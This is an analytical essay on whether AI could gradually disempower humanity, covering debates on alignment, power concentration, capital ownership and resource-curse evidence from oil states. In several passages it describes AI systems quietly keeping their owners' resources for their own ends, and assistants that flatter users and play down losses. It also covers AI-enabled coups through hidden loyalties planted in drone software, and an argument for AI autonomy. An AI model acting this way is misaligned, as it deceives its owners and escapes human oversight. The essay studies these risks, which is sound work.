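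The two sides disagree less here than they appear to. The critic who relied on advice agreed that people would be in trouble if developers aligned every AI system as closely as possible with, say, the mission of a charity. He didn't expect developers to do this, because the people who control organisations would insist on AI systems that answered to them. A principal can be an organisation, so every AI system could be aligned with its principal even if none of them served a particular person. The co-author believed that in 2025 nobody was seriously trying to align AI systems with individual people.

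The critics propose giving people AI representatives of their own. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who welcomed the 2025 paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks the danger would remain even if the world escaped the more sudden disasters, and knows of no good solution. A commenter on his post replied that a properly corrigible AI system, one that accepts correction and control, would be more like artificial legs than a servant who carries you. The commenter argued that it would directly address the loss of power by making the person more capable.

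A co-author answered with a story about monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of them have human representatives who sincerely take their side. But most people in the city work for companies and governments that have other aims and grow faster. The representatives can't do business as freely because they have to look after the monkeys. Eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell the forest, and they go broke paying rent. The story shows how an honest representative can lose, but it assumes that most of the city works for someone other than the monkeys. The critics think most AI systems would go on working for people.

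### Giving up control on purpose

People might also hand over control knowingly. A co-author described someone who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting his AI system take over his domain afterwards and do as it pleases. If enough people accept such offers, everyone else will be under pressure to do the same, because a person who loses out now will have nothing left to protect later.

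This seems to require an AI system with wishes of its own, or at least one whose later wishes nobody has determined. A system that cared only about what its owner wanted would have no use for his domain after he was gone. Davidson accepted that competition could push people to hand power to misaligned systems, and that humanity would be in serious trouble if those systems were misaligned enough. He thought this described the argument better than a spiral in which the economy, culture and the state weaken one another.

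A defender of the paper modeled the pressure with two teams, A and B, each made up of people and AI systems. Whichever team is more powerful at the end of the week survives. The people in A tell their AI systems to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in B ask for the same but insist on staying in charge. The defender predicted that A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in charge.

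A critic asked why there could be only one survivor, and why staying in charge should slow B down. He argued that if alignment is solved, B's systems can compete exactly as A's do and let people decide what to do with the winnings, so B would have almost a 50% chance of winning. He also worked through a case where alignment isn't solved. B's lead over a rival AI company is equally likely to be anything from −3 to +3 months. B spends a month on alignment, which succeeds half the time. It stays ahead only if its lead was more than one month, which has a 1/3 chance. Its chance of winning with aligned AI is therefore 1/3 × 1/2, or 1 in 6.

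That is three times worse than 1 in 2, but B takes the loss only once. The critic thought this was the main point of disagreement. Writers on AI safety call the loss from making a system aligned an "alignment tax", and the defender seemed to expect people to bear it forever. Suppose human oversight cuts B's growth from 50% to 45% a year. After 20 years B is half the size it would have been, and after 100 years about 3%. If B instead loses 10% of its resources once and then grows as fast as A, it stays 10% smaller and can probably look after itself.

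The defender expected the burdens to continue even if alignment was solved, because people would still have to verify that each new system was aligned. Someone who skips the tests will move faster, and most of the time nothing will go wrong. This worry is reasonable for the early years, when the tests are slow, but they may not stay slow once trustworthy AI systems can run them.

### Can an assistant be wiser than its user?

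In 2025, one commenter half-seriously proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", suggesting that an AI system that satisfies people's preferences won't create wisdom they lack. For example, a town councillor may want to be re-elected, to avoid upsetting her party, and not to think about what happens to the town in 30 years. The town could still go bankrupt even if her AI assistant followed all these wishes faithfully.

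This commenter thought Christiano's reasoning went wrong here. If someone ends up miserable after relying on an AI system, that does not necessarily mean the system was misaligned. The councillor's wishes conflict, so no assistant could satisfy them all, and the assistant can influence which ones she acts on. If it opens every conversation with the next election, she will choose one policy, but if it opens with the state of the sewers, she may choose another, and she could sincerely approve of either.

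The commenter considered the obvious reply that the assistant could give more weight to the preferences she would endorse after careful thought. But then the wisdom would come from the developers who chose that weighting, and less wise customers might not buy such an assistant. It would also be designed to change her mind, so she wouldn't fully control it, and the developers might have only one chance to get it right. He could see answers to each of these problems but didn't fully believe any of them.

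Another commenter had written earlier about people whose own values conflict. He thought an AI system that tried to work out what such a person really wanted could reach almost any conclusion, including a terrible one. But he admitted that current AI systems already do a good deal of this kind of interpretation, and that the results are sometimes surprisingly sane.

Someone else replied that it may be enough if a few people listen to good advice, because they will keep their influence while those who ignore it lose theirs. If only 1% of people listened, human influence over the future might fall 100-fold, but only once. The listeners could also teach others to listen. This answers the claim that humanity would lose all its influence, though the other 99% of people would still lose theirs.

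The critic who relied on advice assumed only that powerful people would be modestly wise. He expected them to ask at least once whether they were about to lose their power, and he could not believe that the organisations they ran would fool them all before any of them asked. The councillor ignores the town's future because someone else will be in office by then, but she would probably heed a warning that she was about to lose her own job.

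Defenders of the paper doubted that the answer would always be available. Companies build AI systems to do profitable work, so a system that is very good at contracts and engineering could be mediocre at predicting how institutions decay over decades. There is little good training data on that subject, and nobody can check the predictions quickly. Such a system might tell the directors in good faith that they had nothing to worry about.

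### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of these disputes disappear if both sides agree on what "aligned" means. For example, Critch and Christiano both expected the board that gave up its meetings to lose control of the company, but they disagreed about whether to call its chief executive slightly misaligned or very misaligned. In other disputes, the two sides would still make different predictions even if they agreed on a definition.

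| Question | Words or facts? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a chief executive aligned if it harms the directors once they stop checking it? | Mostly words | Agreeing whether alignment has to last without supervision |
| Is an AI system aligned if it serves a ministry and not the minister? | Words, then facts | Naming the principal, then seeing whom developers build systems to obey |
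| Is an assistant aligned if it lets its user ignore her own long-term interests? | Mostly words | Agreeing which of her conflicting wishes count |
| Does keeping people in charge cost a competitor once or every year? | Facts | Comparing the growth of organisations with and without human oversight |
| Do smarter advisers make it easier for rivals to reach a deal? | Facts | Experiments in which capable AI systems bargain for different people |
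| Will leaders ask whether they are losing power, and act on the answer? | Facts | Watching what they do with such warnings |

Kulveit suggested that a system is aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. He thought gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems met this standard and no small group of people took power. He conceded that it could not happen if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after long reflection. Davidson accepted Kulveit's first definition for the sake of argument but still disagreed. He said that if AI systems met it, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI systems that seek power.

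Davidson did take seriously the possibility that AI systems might be too poorly aligned to look after people's long-term interests, but not so badly aligned that they try to seize power. He thinks this is a distinct danger that deserves some attention, and compares it to the slow catastrophe Christiano described in 2019, but with somewhat better-aligned systems. The cement company's AI chief executive might be an example, since it warned the directors before they cancelled the meetings and never tried to stop the meetings from resuming.

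## Would power pass to AI systems or to a few people?

If every AI system serves whoever owns or runs it, most people could still lose their influence to the owners. This is called power concentration. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that states may stop caring about citizens whose work they don't need, but he doesn't see how the same process would remove the heads of the American and Chinese governments or of the leading AI companies. He grants that humanity as a whole could lose power even with the technical problem of alignment solved, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

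An unemployed miner with no savings may feel little difference between power passing to AI systems and power passing to a few people. One commenter pointed out that a majority of citizens can't reliably get a company to switch off a data centre even now, so power is already very unevenly spread. But the two outcomes call for different remedies, and the members of a small ruling group would at least need food and clean air themselves.

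### The missing story

A long early comment on the paper's forum post makes the same objection in more detail. It relies on three features of the present world that the commenter expects to last. First, developers who want to stop their AI systems from telling serious lies or falsifying measurements will be able to. Second, no powerful society will give highly productive AI systems human-like rights, especially the right to own property, before it is fairly confident that they share human values. Third, no country will think it a good idea to start a war that could destroy humanity.

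If all three hold, a shareholder can find out what her company's AI systems are doing and change it. A senator can see that an automated agency is making people poor, and voters can choose what they read. The commenter was not certain of any of this. They gave a 20% chance that AI systems capable of replacing people would scheme against their developers, and a 10% chance that the systems would lie in serious ways even if they didn't scheme. Together these figures imply about a 28% chance that the first property would fail.

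A co-author of the paper replied that people could lose a lot of power without any of the properties failing completely. Companies already do much of their harm by pursuing profit ruthlessly and saying things that are technically true. He expected the second property to weaken first, because AI systems could make most decisions without having any legal rights. Another commenter suggested that an AI system could work through a willing person. For example, a man might accept $2,000 a month to be the registered owner of a trading company he never looks at. He could legally empty its account at any time, but he has little reason to as long as the payments arrive.

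The first commenter also complained that nobody had told a concrete story in which everyone loses. They said even a caricature would do, if each step was plausible and it ended with AI systems settling the stars while the last people slowly starved. They asked how the shareholders had lost their money and why, when voters were going hungry, no politician could win an election by promising to stop building gold statues to AI gods.

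Davidson tried to write such a story himself. In his version, about 20 companies in several rival blocs build advanced AI. The systems don't seek power, but they use some of their owners' resources for purposes of their own. Owners who tolerate this grow faster than those who don't, and gradually persuade themselves that it is fine and that they shouldn't judge the systems' goals. They buy assistants that play down what is being lost. Eventually, nobody can compete without using systems that keep more than 99% of the value they create. Hundreds of business leaders and officials would have to agree to stop this, and the rival blocs won't let each other's AI inspect their training data to verify a promise. The leaders also have little selfish reason to act, since they expect to live comfortably.

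That story depends on misaligned AI, so Davidson wrote another without it. In theTC second story, companies could sell truthful assistants but find that customers prefer flattering ones. They withdraw the truthful versions, which make the companies look bad, and end up deceiving themselves as well. A few people still want the truth, but they own less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose the important votes.

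Davidson found both stories more convincing than he had expected. He still doubted the second, because employees of AI companies would have strong reasons to want truthful systems and could keep some for internal use. The stories partly meet the commenter's demand, though most people in them survive. The version with aligned AI also requires the most powerful people in the world to go without honest advice that they could easily get.

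### Can people live off what they own?

Like Wiblin, Davidson expects human owners to receive all the income if AI replaces workers and nobody pays the AI systems. He adds that competition gives owners no reason to let AI systems own anything, because an owner can tell her systems to make as much money as possible without consulting her.

He thinks AI systems might have nothing left to save even if they earned wages. Companies could keep making copies until an AI worker's pay covered only its computing power, and governments could tax any surplus. One objection is that companies compete too, yet some still earn more than their costs and grow enormous. AI systems might also record what they want for themselves as a business expense, which would make it hard to tax.

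A co-author of the paper said he had little idea what the companies he owned shares in were doing, and suspected that many chief executives didn't understand their own companies either. The commenter who had asked for a story replied that shareholders still collect the profits, and could probably spend them on art or on filling the world with happy lizards if they wanted to.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that AI would freeze today's inequality. Everyone would have an equally good AI investment adviser, so everyone would earn the same return. Suppose one woman has $10,000, another has $10 million, and all investments rise 100-fold in value. The first would then have $1 million and the second $1 billion, which is still a thousand times as much. The first woman couldn't catch up by working harder or starting a business, because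 AI would do both better. This would be bad for anyone who starts with nothing, but AI systems would gain no wealth from it.

*Dos Capital*, a reply to a similar argument about inequality, accepts that the conclusion follows if people keep their capital, but questions the assumption that they would.

### The landowner and the mill

Duvenaud's comparison with the English aristocracy is one reason to doubt it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge had already developed the comparison in detail in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024). He notes that landowners went from dominating society to being a minor force at best within 100 to 200 years. Kulveit cites the essay in his reply to Davidson.

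Suppose an English lord in 1780 owns an estate of wheat farms. He knows what each field yields, and his tenants have nowhere else to go, so he can set rents that take nearly everything they produce beyond what they live on. Then a man asks to lease a field beside the river for a cotton mill. The lord doesn't know how much a mill could earn there, so he asks for a little more than a wheat farmer would pay. He can't ask for much more because the man could lease a riverside field from another landowner. The mill owner makes ten times the rent in profit and uses it to build a second mill.

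The lord would have done better to buy a share of every new business, but most of them didn't exist yet, and many founders didn't need his money because they began with a small loan and paid for each expansion out of profits. Beren thinks investors have the same problem today, since an index fund follows large established companies and nobody can buy a piece of every start-up. Even an investor who picks the right company usually has much less say in it than its managers, who know and care more about that one business. AI managers would widen this gap by working faster and coordinating better with one another.

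Beren argues that even small losses in each round of growth will eventually dilute the original owners' share. If they start with everything and lose 1% of their share each round, they have 37% after 100 rounds. He thinks established owners probably capture less than half the value created by new growth. If they lost half their share each round, they would have 3% after five rounds.

But a smaller share of a larger economy can be worth more. If the economy had grown 1,000-fold by the time the owners held 3% of it, they would be 30 times as rich as when they started. Beren expects most people to live better for decades or even centuries, and thinks their political power might outlast their economic power. He therefore predicts what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, and leaves open whether people would survive in the long run.

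Readers of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether aristocrats kept their wealth. One noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this average counts only the survivors. If even one Briton in a thousand still lived off inherited land, there would be about 68,000 such people, far more than the roughly 1,500 nobles under discussion.

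A more serious problem with the comparison is that the mill owner was a person. The aristocrats' losses show that one group of people can replace another, which is just as consistent with power concentrating in a few people. Wealth would pass to AI systems only if they could hold property, legally or in practice, and use it for their own purposes. One reader made a related point about alignment. If the aristocrats had owned 90% of the capital, and 90% of all industrialists and workers had been completely devoted to making them richer, the aristocrats would probably have kept their share.

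### Who can buy in, and who protects the title?

In 2025, a defender of the paper pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A good AI adviser can't help people buy shares they can't legally buy. The economist Philip Trammell describes this as part of a wider trend towards private investment. He writes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the sultan of Oman can hold xAI directly, but an ordinary American retirement account can't.

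Another commenter replied that such rules would exclude AI systems at least as firmly as people. If only a few investors could buy into the best companies, wealth would concentrate among those investors. The defender answered that AI systems inside a successful company could copy themselves and quickly build on their advantage. The commenter couldn't see why they would do this faster than a human insider with equally capable AI. On the evidence they offered, the commenter seems right, and the rules are mainly a reason to expect rule by a few people. The rules would matter less if the AI companies listed their shares publicly, though early investors might already have taken much of the gain by then.

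Kulveit also argued that ownership depends on the state to enforce it. Davidson replied that this is already true, so he didn't see what AI would change. The defender answered that people can now recover from a theft. A nurse who loses $50,000 of savings still has next month's salary, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing. If machines did all the work, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

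This is a strong reply, and it applies to the rich too. They could afford guards, lobbyists and lawyers, but they would depend on whoever controlled the courts and police. The rich could also lose their position legally. One commenter imagined a few French nobles making the kingdom's laws and finances so complicated that the other nobles lost theirs by due process.

### What happened to the king's powers

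Kulveit used the British tax office, which still collects money in the king's name, to show that formal power can outlast real power. A shareholder might likewise still own a company on paper while AI systems decided what it did.

The commenter who objected that kings lost their powers through violence argued that the struggle continued after the fall of James II. A later king provoked a revolution in America by imposing unpopular taxes, and French revolutionaries beheaded Louis XVI. On this account, only then could Parliament get the rest of the British kings' powers by asking for them, and the kings agreed because they wanted to keep their castle and their lives. The equivalent with AI would be violent takeovers in some countries, followed by peaceful surrenders in others.

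Another commenter doubted that medieval kings had ever held the power they claimed. Wealthy lords tolerated a king partly because his court let them settle disputes without much bloodshed, and they could remove a king who became too unpopular. When later kings came closer to holding the power they claimed, the old reason for having a king disappeared.

The commenter who emphasised violence thought that persuasion had played a smaller part but was closer to the paper's argument. Most of the best writers were commoners. The French court read Voltaire because he was wittier than its flatterers, and some aristocrats came to agree that they should have less power. AI systems that wrote most of what people read might similarly persuade them to give up control. But witty writing was scarce in the 18th century, and advanced AI would make it cheap. People who favoured human control might be able to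 make their side equally entertaining by paying for only 1% of what AI wrote.

Davidson expected wealthy people to shape culture through what they bought. Kulveit replied that culture forms their preferences. He thinks, for example, that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have almost no money influence Elon Musk's opinions. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produced culture, and so would still control its influence.

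The history supports Kulveit's narrower claim that a title alone doesn't keep its holder in charge. But at each stage the king's power went to other people, such as lords, members of Parliament and ministers. Kulveit's example shows how a human owner might lose power, but he needs a further argument that no other person would gain it. He argues that government AI systems would serve the state rather than the officials who run it, which Davidson disputes.

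### Taking power and no longer needing to share it

A small group could also use AI to take power on purpose, as Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Suppose a president loses an election and orders the army to keep her in office. Today she would need thousands of soldiers and officials to obey her. If drones guard the capital and AI systems run the ministries, she may need only control of those systems. Alternatively, the head of the company that supplies the drones might stage a coup himself, using instructions he had secretly put in their software to make them obey him.

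People can lose power in the other way without anyone planning it. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that powerful actors will lose their reason to invest in ordinary people once AI can do the work. They compare this to how some resource-rich states neglect their citizens. In an earlier essay with the same title, Drago compared advanced AI to coal or oil, because only very wealthy actors can develop it and a few of them will control it. For example, a finance minister might close a technical college because its graduates no longer add to tax revenue. She breaks no law and may regret the closure. If every ministry reasons like this, people without capital lose their remaining ways to rise, and today's rulers stay in power indefinitely.

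Davidson thinks this is a real risk, but worries more about coups because they would leave even fewer people with power. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, warns against reading it only as a complaint about inequality. It is also about the position of humanity as a whole and whether people could still change their society.

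Rule by a few people might not last. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person plotting a coup makes it much easier for misaligned AI to take over, because the plotter has to trust AI systems to seize power for her and can't easily have people monitor them during the coup. She could therefore lose power if the systems stopped obeying her.

Even if they did, everyone else would depend on what the rulers wanted. One commenter thought that rulers would easily have enough resources to keep humanity alive, but that a ruler might come to prefer using those resources for something else, such as replacing people with beings the ruler considered better. There are many versions of this idea, and each ruler would need to like only one. Davidson replied that keeping everyone alive would take even fewer resources than the commenter seemed to think, even if each person had up to eight children.

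The remedies differ because each one protects against a particular kind of loss.

| | Deliberate seizure | Lost incentives | Loss to AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A small group uses AI to take power illegally | Rulers and owners stop needing everyone else | AI systems come to hold resources and use them for their own purposes |
| What would help | AI that refuses to assist a coup, with outside checks for hidden loyalties | Wide ownership, taxes on capital, and technology that keeps people useful | Reliable alignment and limits on AI systems that can support themselves |
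| What would not be enough | Sharing out profits, because the new rulers could take them back | AI that refuses illegal orders, because neglect is usually legal | Wide ownership, if the owners can't direct what they own |

*The Intelligence Curse* recommends developing technology that keeps people relevant, so that the powerful still have a reason to care about them. Trammell thinks a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital may be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality after full automation. His conclusion assumes that the world is stable enough for families to keep their fortunes and that the rich don't give away far more than they do now.

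Davidson suggests giving everyone capital. Suppose a government taxes AI and gives each citizen $200,000, which they must invest and from which they may spend only the returns. If returns average 5%, each citizen has $10,000 a year without the government having to approve another payment. This would protect people from a government that lost interest in helping them, but not from one that confiscated their investments.

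Beren wants to prevent AI systems from supporting themselves, copying themselves and pursuing long-term aims without human direction. He thinks companies have little reason to build systems that do these things, because obedient ones are just as useful. One reader disagreed, arguing that an employee who can pursue a long-term goal is worth more than one who can't.

Some of these remedies conflict. AI systems that strictly followed human instructions, as Beren wants, would be less likely to take resources for themselves. But they would also make obedient soldiers for the president who lost her election, unless their developers had made an exception for illegal orders. Even if they worked exactly as intended, the finance minister could still close the college.

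### Would a peaceful decline be bad?

Some readers thought that people might lose much of their power without anything going wrong. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to a summary of the paper, compared humanity to the aristocracy, whose loss of influence few people now regret. Many aristocrats became better off as the economy grew, and so did nearly everyone else. The commenter argued that if AI systems can have interests that matter morally, they should be free to pursue their own aims peacefully and lawfully, as children are when they grow up. The line between biological and silicon minds seemed arbitrary to the commenter, who thought it made more sense to ask which beings are sentient.

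*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses Beren's comparison in the same way. It describes a future in which people and AI systems share control of the planet, to the benefit of both.

One commenter, asked what people would have to trade if machines did almost everything better, answered that people could own land, businesses and investments, and live off them as retired people do now. The commenter argued that the law would protect them even though they were weaker. Any one person is already helpless against the rest of society, yet most people don't live in fear of it.

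Another reader was unconvinced, because chimpanzees could not have made a law that kept humans out of their forests. The retired person's protection comes from a society of people who expect to grow old themselves and can understand and contest the rules. It is much less clear why AI systems would maintain such a law if they no longer needed people.

That reader also doubted that people's investments would keep up. Suppose people own 90% of all capital and earn 5% a year, while AI systems own 10% and earn 7%. If both reinvest everything, people own about 58% after 100 years and 17% after 200. Their wealth has still grown about 17,000-fold over the 200 years, so the calculation doesn't imply that anyone would be poor, but with a smaller share people would depend more on the goodwill of others.

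A commenter under *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* made the same moral case, adding that aristocrats had different interests. The commenter said that some became industrialists, and that over time many came to value other people's welfare above the dominance of their own class. A critic asked whether this meant surrendering in advance to whoever takes over, and if so, "can I have all your stuff?" The critic argued that people can always avoid disappointment by deciding to approve of whatever happens, and thought the more important question was whether the new rulers would care about people. Another reader doubted they would, citing how humans treat the animals they eat.

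Davidson thinks that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, whether or not AI systems have interests. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI system might make better decisions for them than they would make themselves. This is a reason to hand some decisions to trustworthy systems, but people would have to know that the systems were trustworthy before they lost the ability to take the decisions back.

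The moral objection is strongest against the view that any fall in humanity's share of power is bad in itself. The objection depends on AI systems having lives that matter, on their using power well, and on people remaining safe. It doesn't apply if the power goes to a few people. The aristocracy's decline looks good in hindsight because millions of others gained a say, and most people would lose that say in a world run by one president with obedient machines.

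## Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Kulveit and colleagues claim that institutions have served people mainly because they couldn't run without their work, and much of what the paper adds to the debate depends on this claim. If people have schools and the vote because of moral progress or good laws instead, machines could take over people's work without putting schools or the vote at risk. The most useful evidence comes from places that needed their people less than usual.

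### Kings, taxes and soldiers

The best-known historical version of the claim is in Charles Tilly's 1990 book *Coercion, Capital, and European States*. Tilly argued that European rulers spent most of their effort on war, for which they needed money and men from their subjects. Subjects hid their grain, ran away from recruiters and sometimes rebelled. Rulers often found it easier to bargain than to use force, and over several centuries these bargains produced assemblies, courts and eventually pensions, which few rulers had intended.

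Suppose a king wants £1,000 from a town of weavers. He can send soldiers to seize it, but they cost £400, leaving him £600. The weavers offer him £800 if someone they choose can approve next year's tax. The king accepts because he ends up with £200 more. If he later finds a silver mine, he may stop caring about the weavers' money. If he finds soldiers who cost only £50, he would still want the money but have no reason to bargain, because seizing it would leave him £950. Advanced AI could do both for a government, by giving it another source of revenue and by making force cheap.

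Tilly's history also shows that a state can badly need people without serving them. Russia had few rich towns to bargain with, and its tsars got taxes and soldiers from the peasants by giving landlords power over them, which made the peasants serfs. People gain from being needed only if they can refuse to cooperate and are hard to coerce.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to schools, saying that states educated their people because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, and that this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations. But Agustina Paglayan, a political scientist they cite on education, has argued that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil conflict to teach children to obey. A state's need for its people may explain why it builds schools, but it doesn't ensure that the lessons are good for the children.

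### Governments that live on oil

Oil states offer a more recent test. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory of the rentier state in a 1987 book they edited. A rent here is income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field. In Beblawi's definition, a rentier state gets its rents from foreigners, the money goes directly to the government, and only a few people work to produce it. Luciani argued that such a government can tax its people lightly or not at all, and that people who pay little tax are less likely to demand a say in government.

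The political scientist Michael Ross tested the link statistically in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and checked whether fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted the score five years later. He accounted for the state's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, whether it belonged to the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and the year.

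Ross estimated that a state with oil exports of about 45% of GDP, as in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, would lose 1.5 points because of its oil. Exports of farm products did not have this effect. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the earnings go to them or to private companies.

The effect was larger in poor countries. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that finds a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. If its income per person had been $800, it would lose 0.93 points over five years, even after counting the benefit of becoming richer, compared with 0.16 points if its income had been $8,000.

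It is harder to tell whether oil had this effect because governments depended less on taxpayers. When Ross controlled for the share of government revenue that came from personal and corporate taxes, the oil effect shrank by only 17%. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, doubted the mechanism because heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

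An experiment by Laura Paler with 1,863 villagers in the Blora district of Indonesia gives the theory some support. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reports that villagers monitored officials more closely when the experiment presented public money as taxes, but not when it was presented as a windfall.

This experiment tests whether people who pay taxes ask more of their government. The argument about AI depends on a different claim, that a government listens less when it doesn't need people's taxes. People who lose their jobs to machines may still ask a lot of their government, even if they no longer pay income tax.

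Other explanations of the oil effect don't involve dependence. Oil money makes power more valuable, for example, so a ruler may fight harder to keep it. Rulers also use oil money to buy support, which suggests they still fear their people. A ruler with automated police might not have to buy the people's support.

### Does the oil effect survive a longer comparison?

Norway and Saudi Arabia differ in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences might explain why only one is a democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore studied how each country changed over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no evidence that oil or other resources made countries less democratic. They also examined 53 resource-reliant states individually and judged that 45 had benefited politically or been unaffected.

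Ross's 2001 results were vulnerable to this objection. He reported in a footnote that the oil effect lost statistical significance when he used fixed effects, a method that controls for lasting differences between countries.

Ross later defended the effect with Jørgen Juel Andersen in *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014). They reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and argued that most of those two centuries were of little use for studying oil's effect. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies also kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry or negotiated better terms.

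Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted a country as an oil producer only if it produced at least $500 of oil per person, the difference was fivefold. Oil's effect after about 1980 also appeared in models with fixed effects.

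They also criticised how Haber and Menaldo had judged the 53 states. Most of these states had become more democratic, but countries without much oil had made far more progress, so the gains did not show that oil was harmless to democracy.

Picking a turning point after looking at the data risks mistaking chance for a pattern. But Andersen and Ross had a good historical reason for theirs, and they got similar results with any year from 1982 to 1990. The timing also supports the argument about dependence, because oil seems to have mattered little until governments received the money from it.

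In his 2015 review, Ross described a statistical summary of 246 estimates from 29 studies. The summary found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Ross concluded that oil helps autocracies survive but that its effect on existing democracies is unclear. Some studies found that it makes them more stable, and others did not.

Ross had taken a side in the debate he was reviewing, and the debate has continued. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy. Smith and Waldner (2021) argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that researchers have mistaken the results of particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern.

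*Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2020) raises the subtler problem that oil may affect which countries exist. Two tiny Arabian monarchies might be equally autocratic, but the one with oil becomes an independent country while a larger neighbour absorbs the other. A list of the world's countries would then include the autocracy with oil but not the one without it, which would make oil look worse for democracy than it is.

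Oil money has probably helped autocrats keep power since about 1980, though researchers still dispute how much of this happened outside the Middle East. The evidence gives much less reason to think that a secure democracy will collapse when its government finds another source of income.

### Rich democracies and people with little leverage

Norway's fuel exports were about 13% of its GDP in 1995, and it remained a democracy. Botswana's exports of minerals other than fuel were worth 35% of its GDP, the highest share in Ross's 2001 data, yet it has held multiparty elections since independence in 1966.

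Latin America fits the theory even less well. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, oil-rich countries there have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. The political scientist Thad Dunning explains this by inequality. Where a few families own most of the wealth, they fear that poor voters will tax it away. Oil gives the government another way to pay for schools and hospitals, so the rich have less reason to oppose democracy. AI might not have this effect, because voters might want to tax the AI companies themselves.

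None of these countries stopped needing people. Norway still relies on Norwegians to pay income tax, staff its hospitals and serve in its army. It was also a democracy long before it found oil. Norway is therefore good evidence that strong institutions can survive when a state becomes somewhat less dependent on its people, but we can't tell from its example whether they would survive if nearly all of that dependence disappeared.

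People have also won rights without being able to stop the economy. In March 1990, disabled protesters left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the US Capitol to demand a law against discrimination. Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act that summer. Many of the protesters could not have threatened a costly strike, but they had votes, a strong moral case and the sympathy of people who knew that they or their children might become disabled.

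A country doesn't always treat people better when it needs their labour more. In Kuwait and Qatar, foreigners do most of the work but can't vote, and employers can replace them fairly easily. Citizens receive generous public services even though the economy needs much less of their labour.

These cases make it hard to defend the word "only" in Kulveit and colleagues' claim that societies have stayed aligned with people "only because of the necessity of human participation". But the protesters at the Capitol appealed to lawmakers in a country that needed most of its citizens. If no citizen had any economic leverage, the protesters might have found fewer powerful people with a reason to listen.

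### Could elections and courts hold on their own?

In places where local governments received oil money or similar windfalls, elections continued, but voters seem to have lost some of their power to keep officials honest. Ross's 2015 review describes seven studies of such places, in countries including Brazil, India and the United States. All seven found that local officials stayed in office longer. In Brazil, a 10% increase in federal transfers raised the corruption that auditors found by 10 to 12 percentage points, and candidates for mayor were less educated.

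Ross's 2001 estimates suggest that the loss of democracy might be limited. In his main model, each extra percentage point of GDP from fuel exports lowers the democracy score by about 0.035 points. If this held far beyond his data, a country whose fuel exports equaled its entire GDP would lose about 3.5 points out of 10. A tenfold rise in income per person would add back about 2.1 points. These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because every state he studied still needed human officials and soldiers.

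Courts depend on those officials even more directly. When a court orders a president to release a prisoner, she can ignore the ruling only if the guards obey her instead of the judge. If machines guard the prison, the result depends on whose orders they follow. Engineers could build them to obey the court, which would make its rulings harder to ignore than they are today. But the president might then try to have the software changed, and the judge would need people or other machines to stop her.

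Habits and norms could slow her down. Officials who have spent their careers in a democracy may refuse to change the software even if nobody would punish them. Their successors may be less reluctant if they have never seen a government face consequences for ignoring a court. Elections and courts could plausibly last for decades after most people lost their economic leverage, especially in countries where they were already strong. It is much harder to see what would restore them after one serious breach if the government controlled an automated police force.

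### Do harmful ideas die with their hosts?

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar claim about culture. They draw on Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how customs and beliefs spread and change in ways that resemble biological evolution. A custom may spread because it helps people, as a good recipe does, or because it exploits their weaknesses. A community whose customs harm it badly enough tends to lose out to its neighbours, and the customs disappear with it.

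But a harmful custom can spread widely if people pass it on before it kills them. Suppose a creed kills each believer ten years after conversion, but each believer first converts two other people. The number of believers doubles every decade until no one is left to convert. Smoking has spread a little like this, since it usually kills smokers long after others have copied them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, have survived for more than two centuries by converting adults and taking in children, though only a handful of members remain.

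Competition between communities is also slow. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of how often small groups in New Guinea died out or broke up to estimate that a custom that was good for the group would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. The process may help explain very old customs, but it can't have had much effect on social media. Such competition also requires separate communities with different customs, so it would protect people less if everyone shared one global culture.

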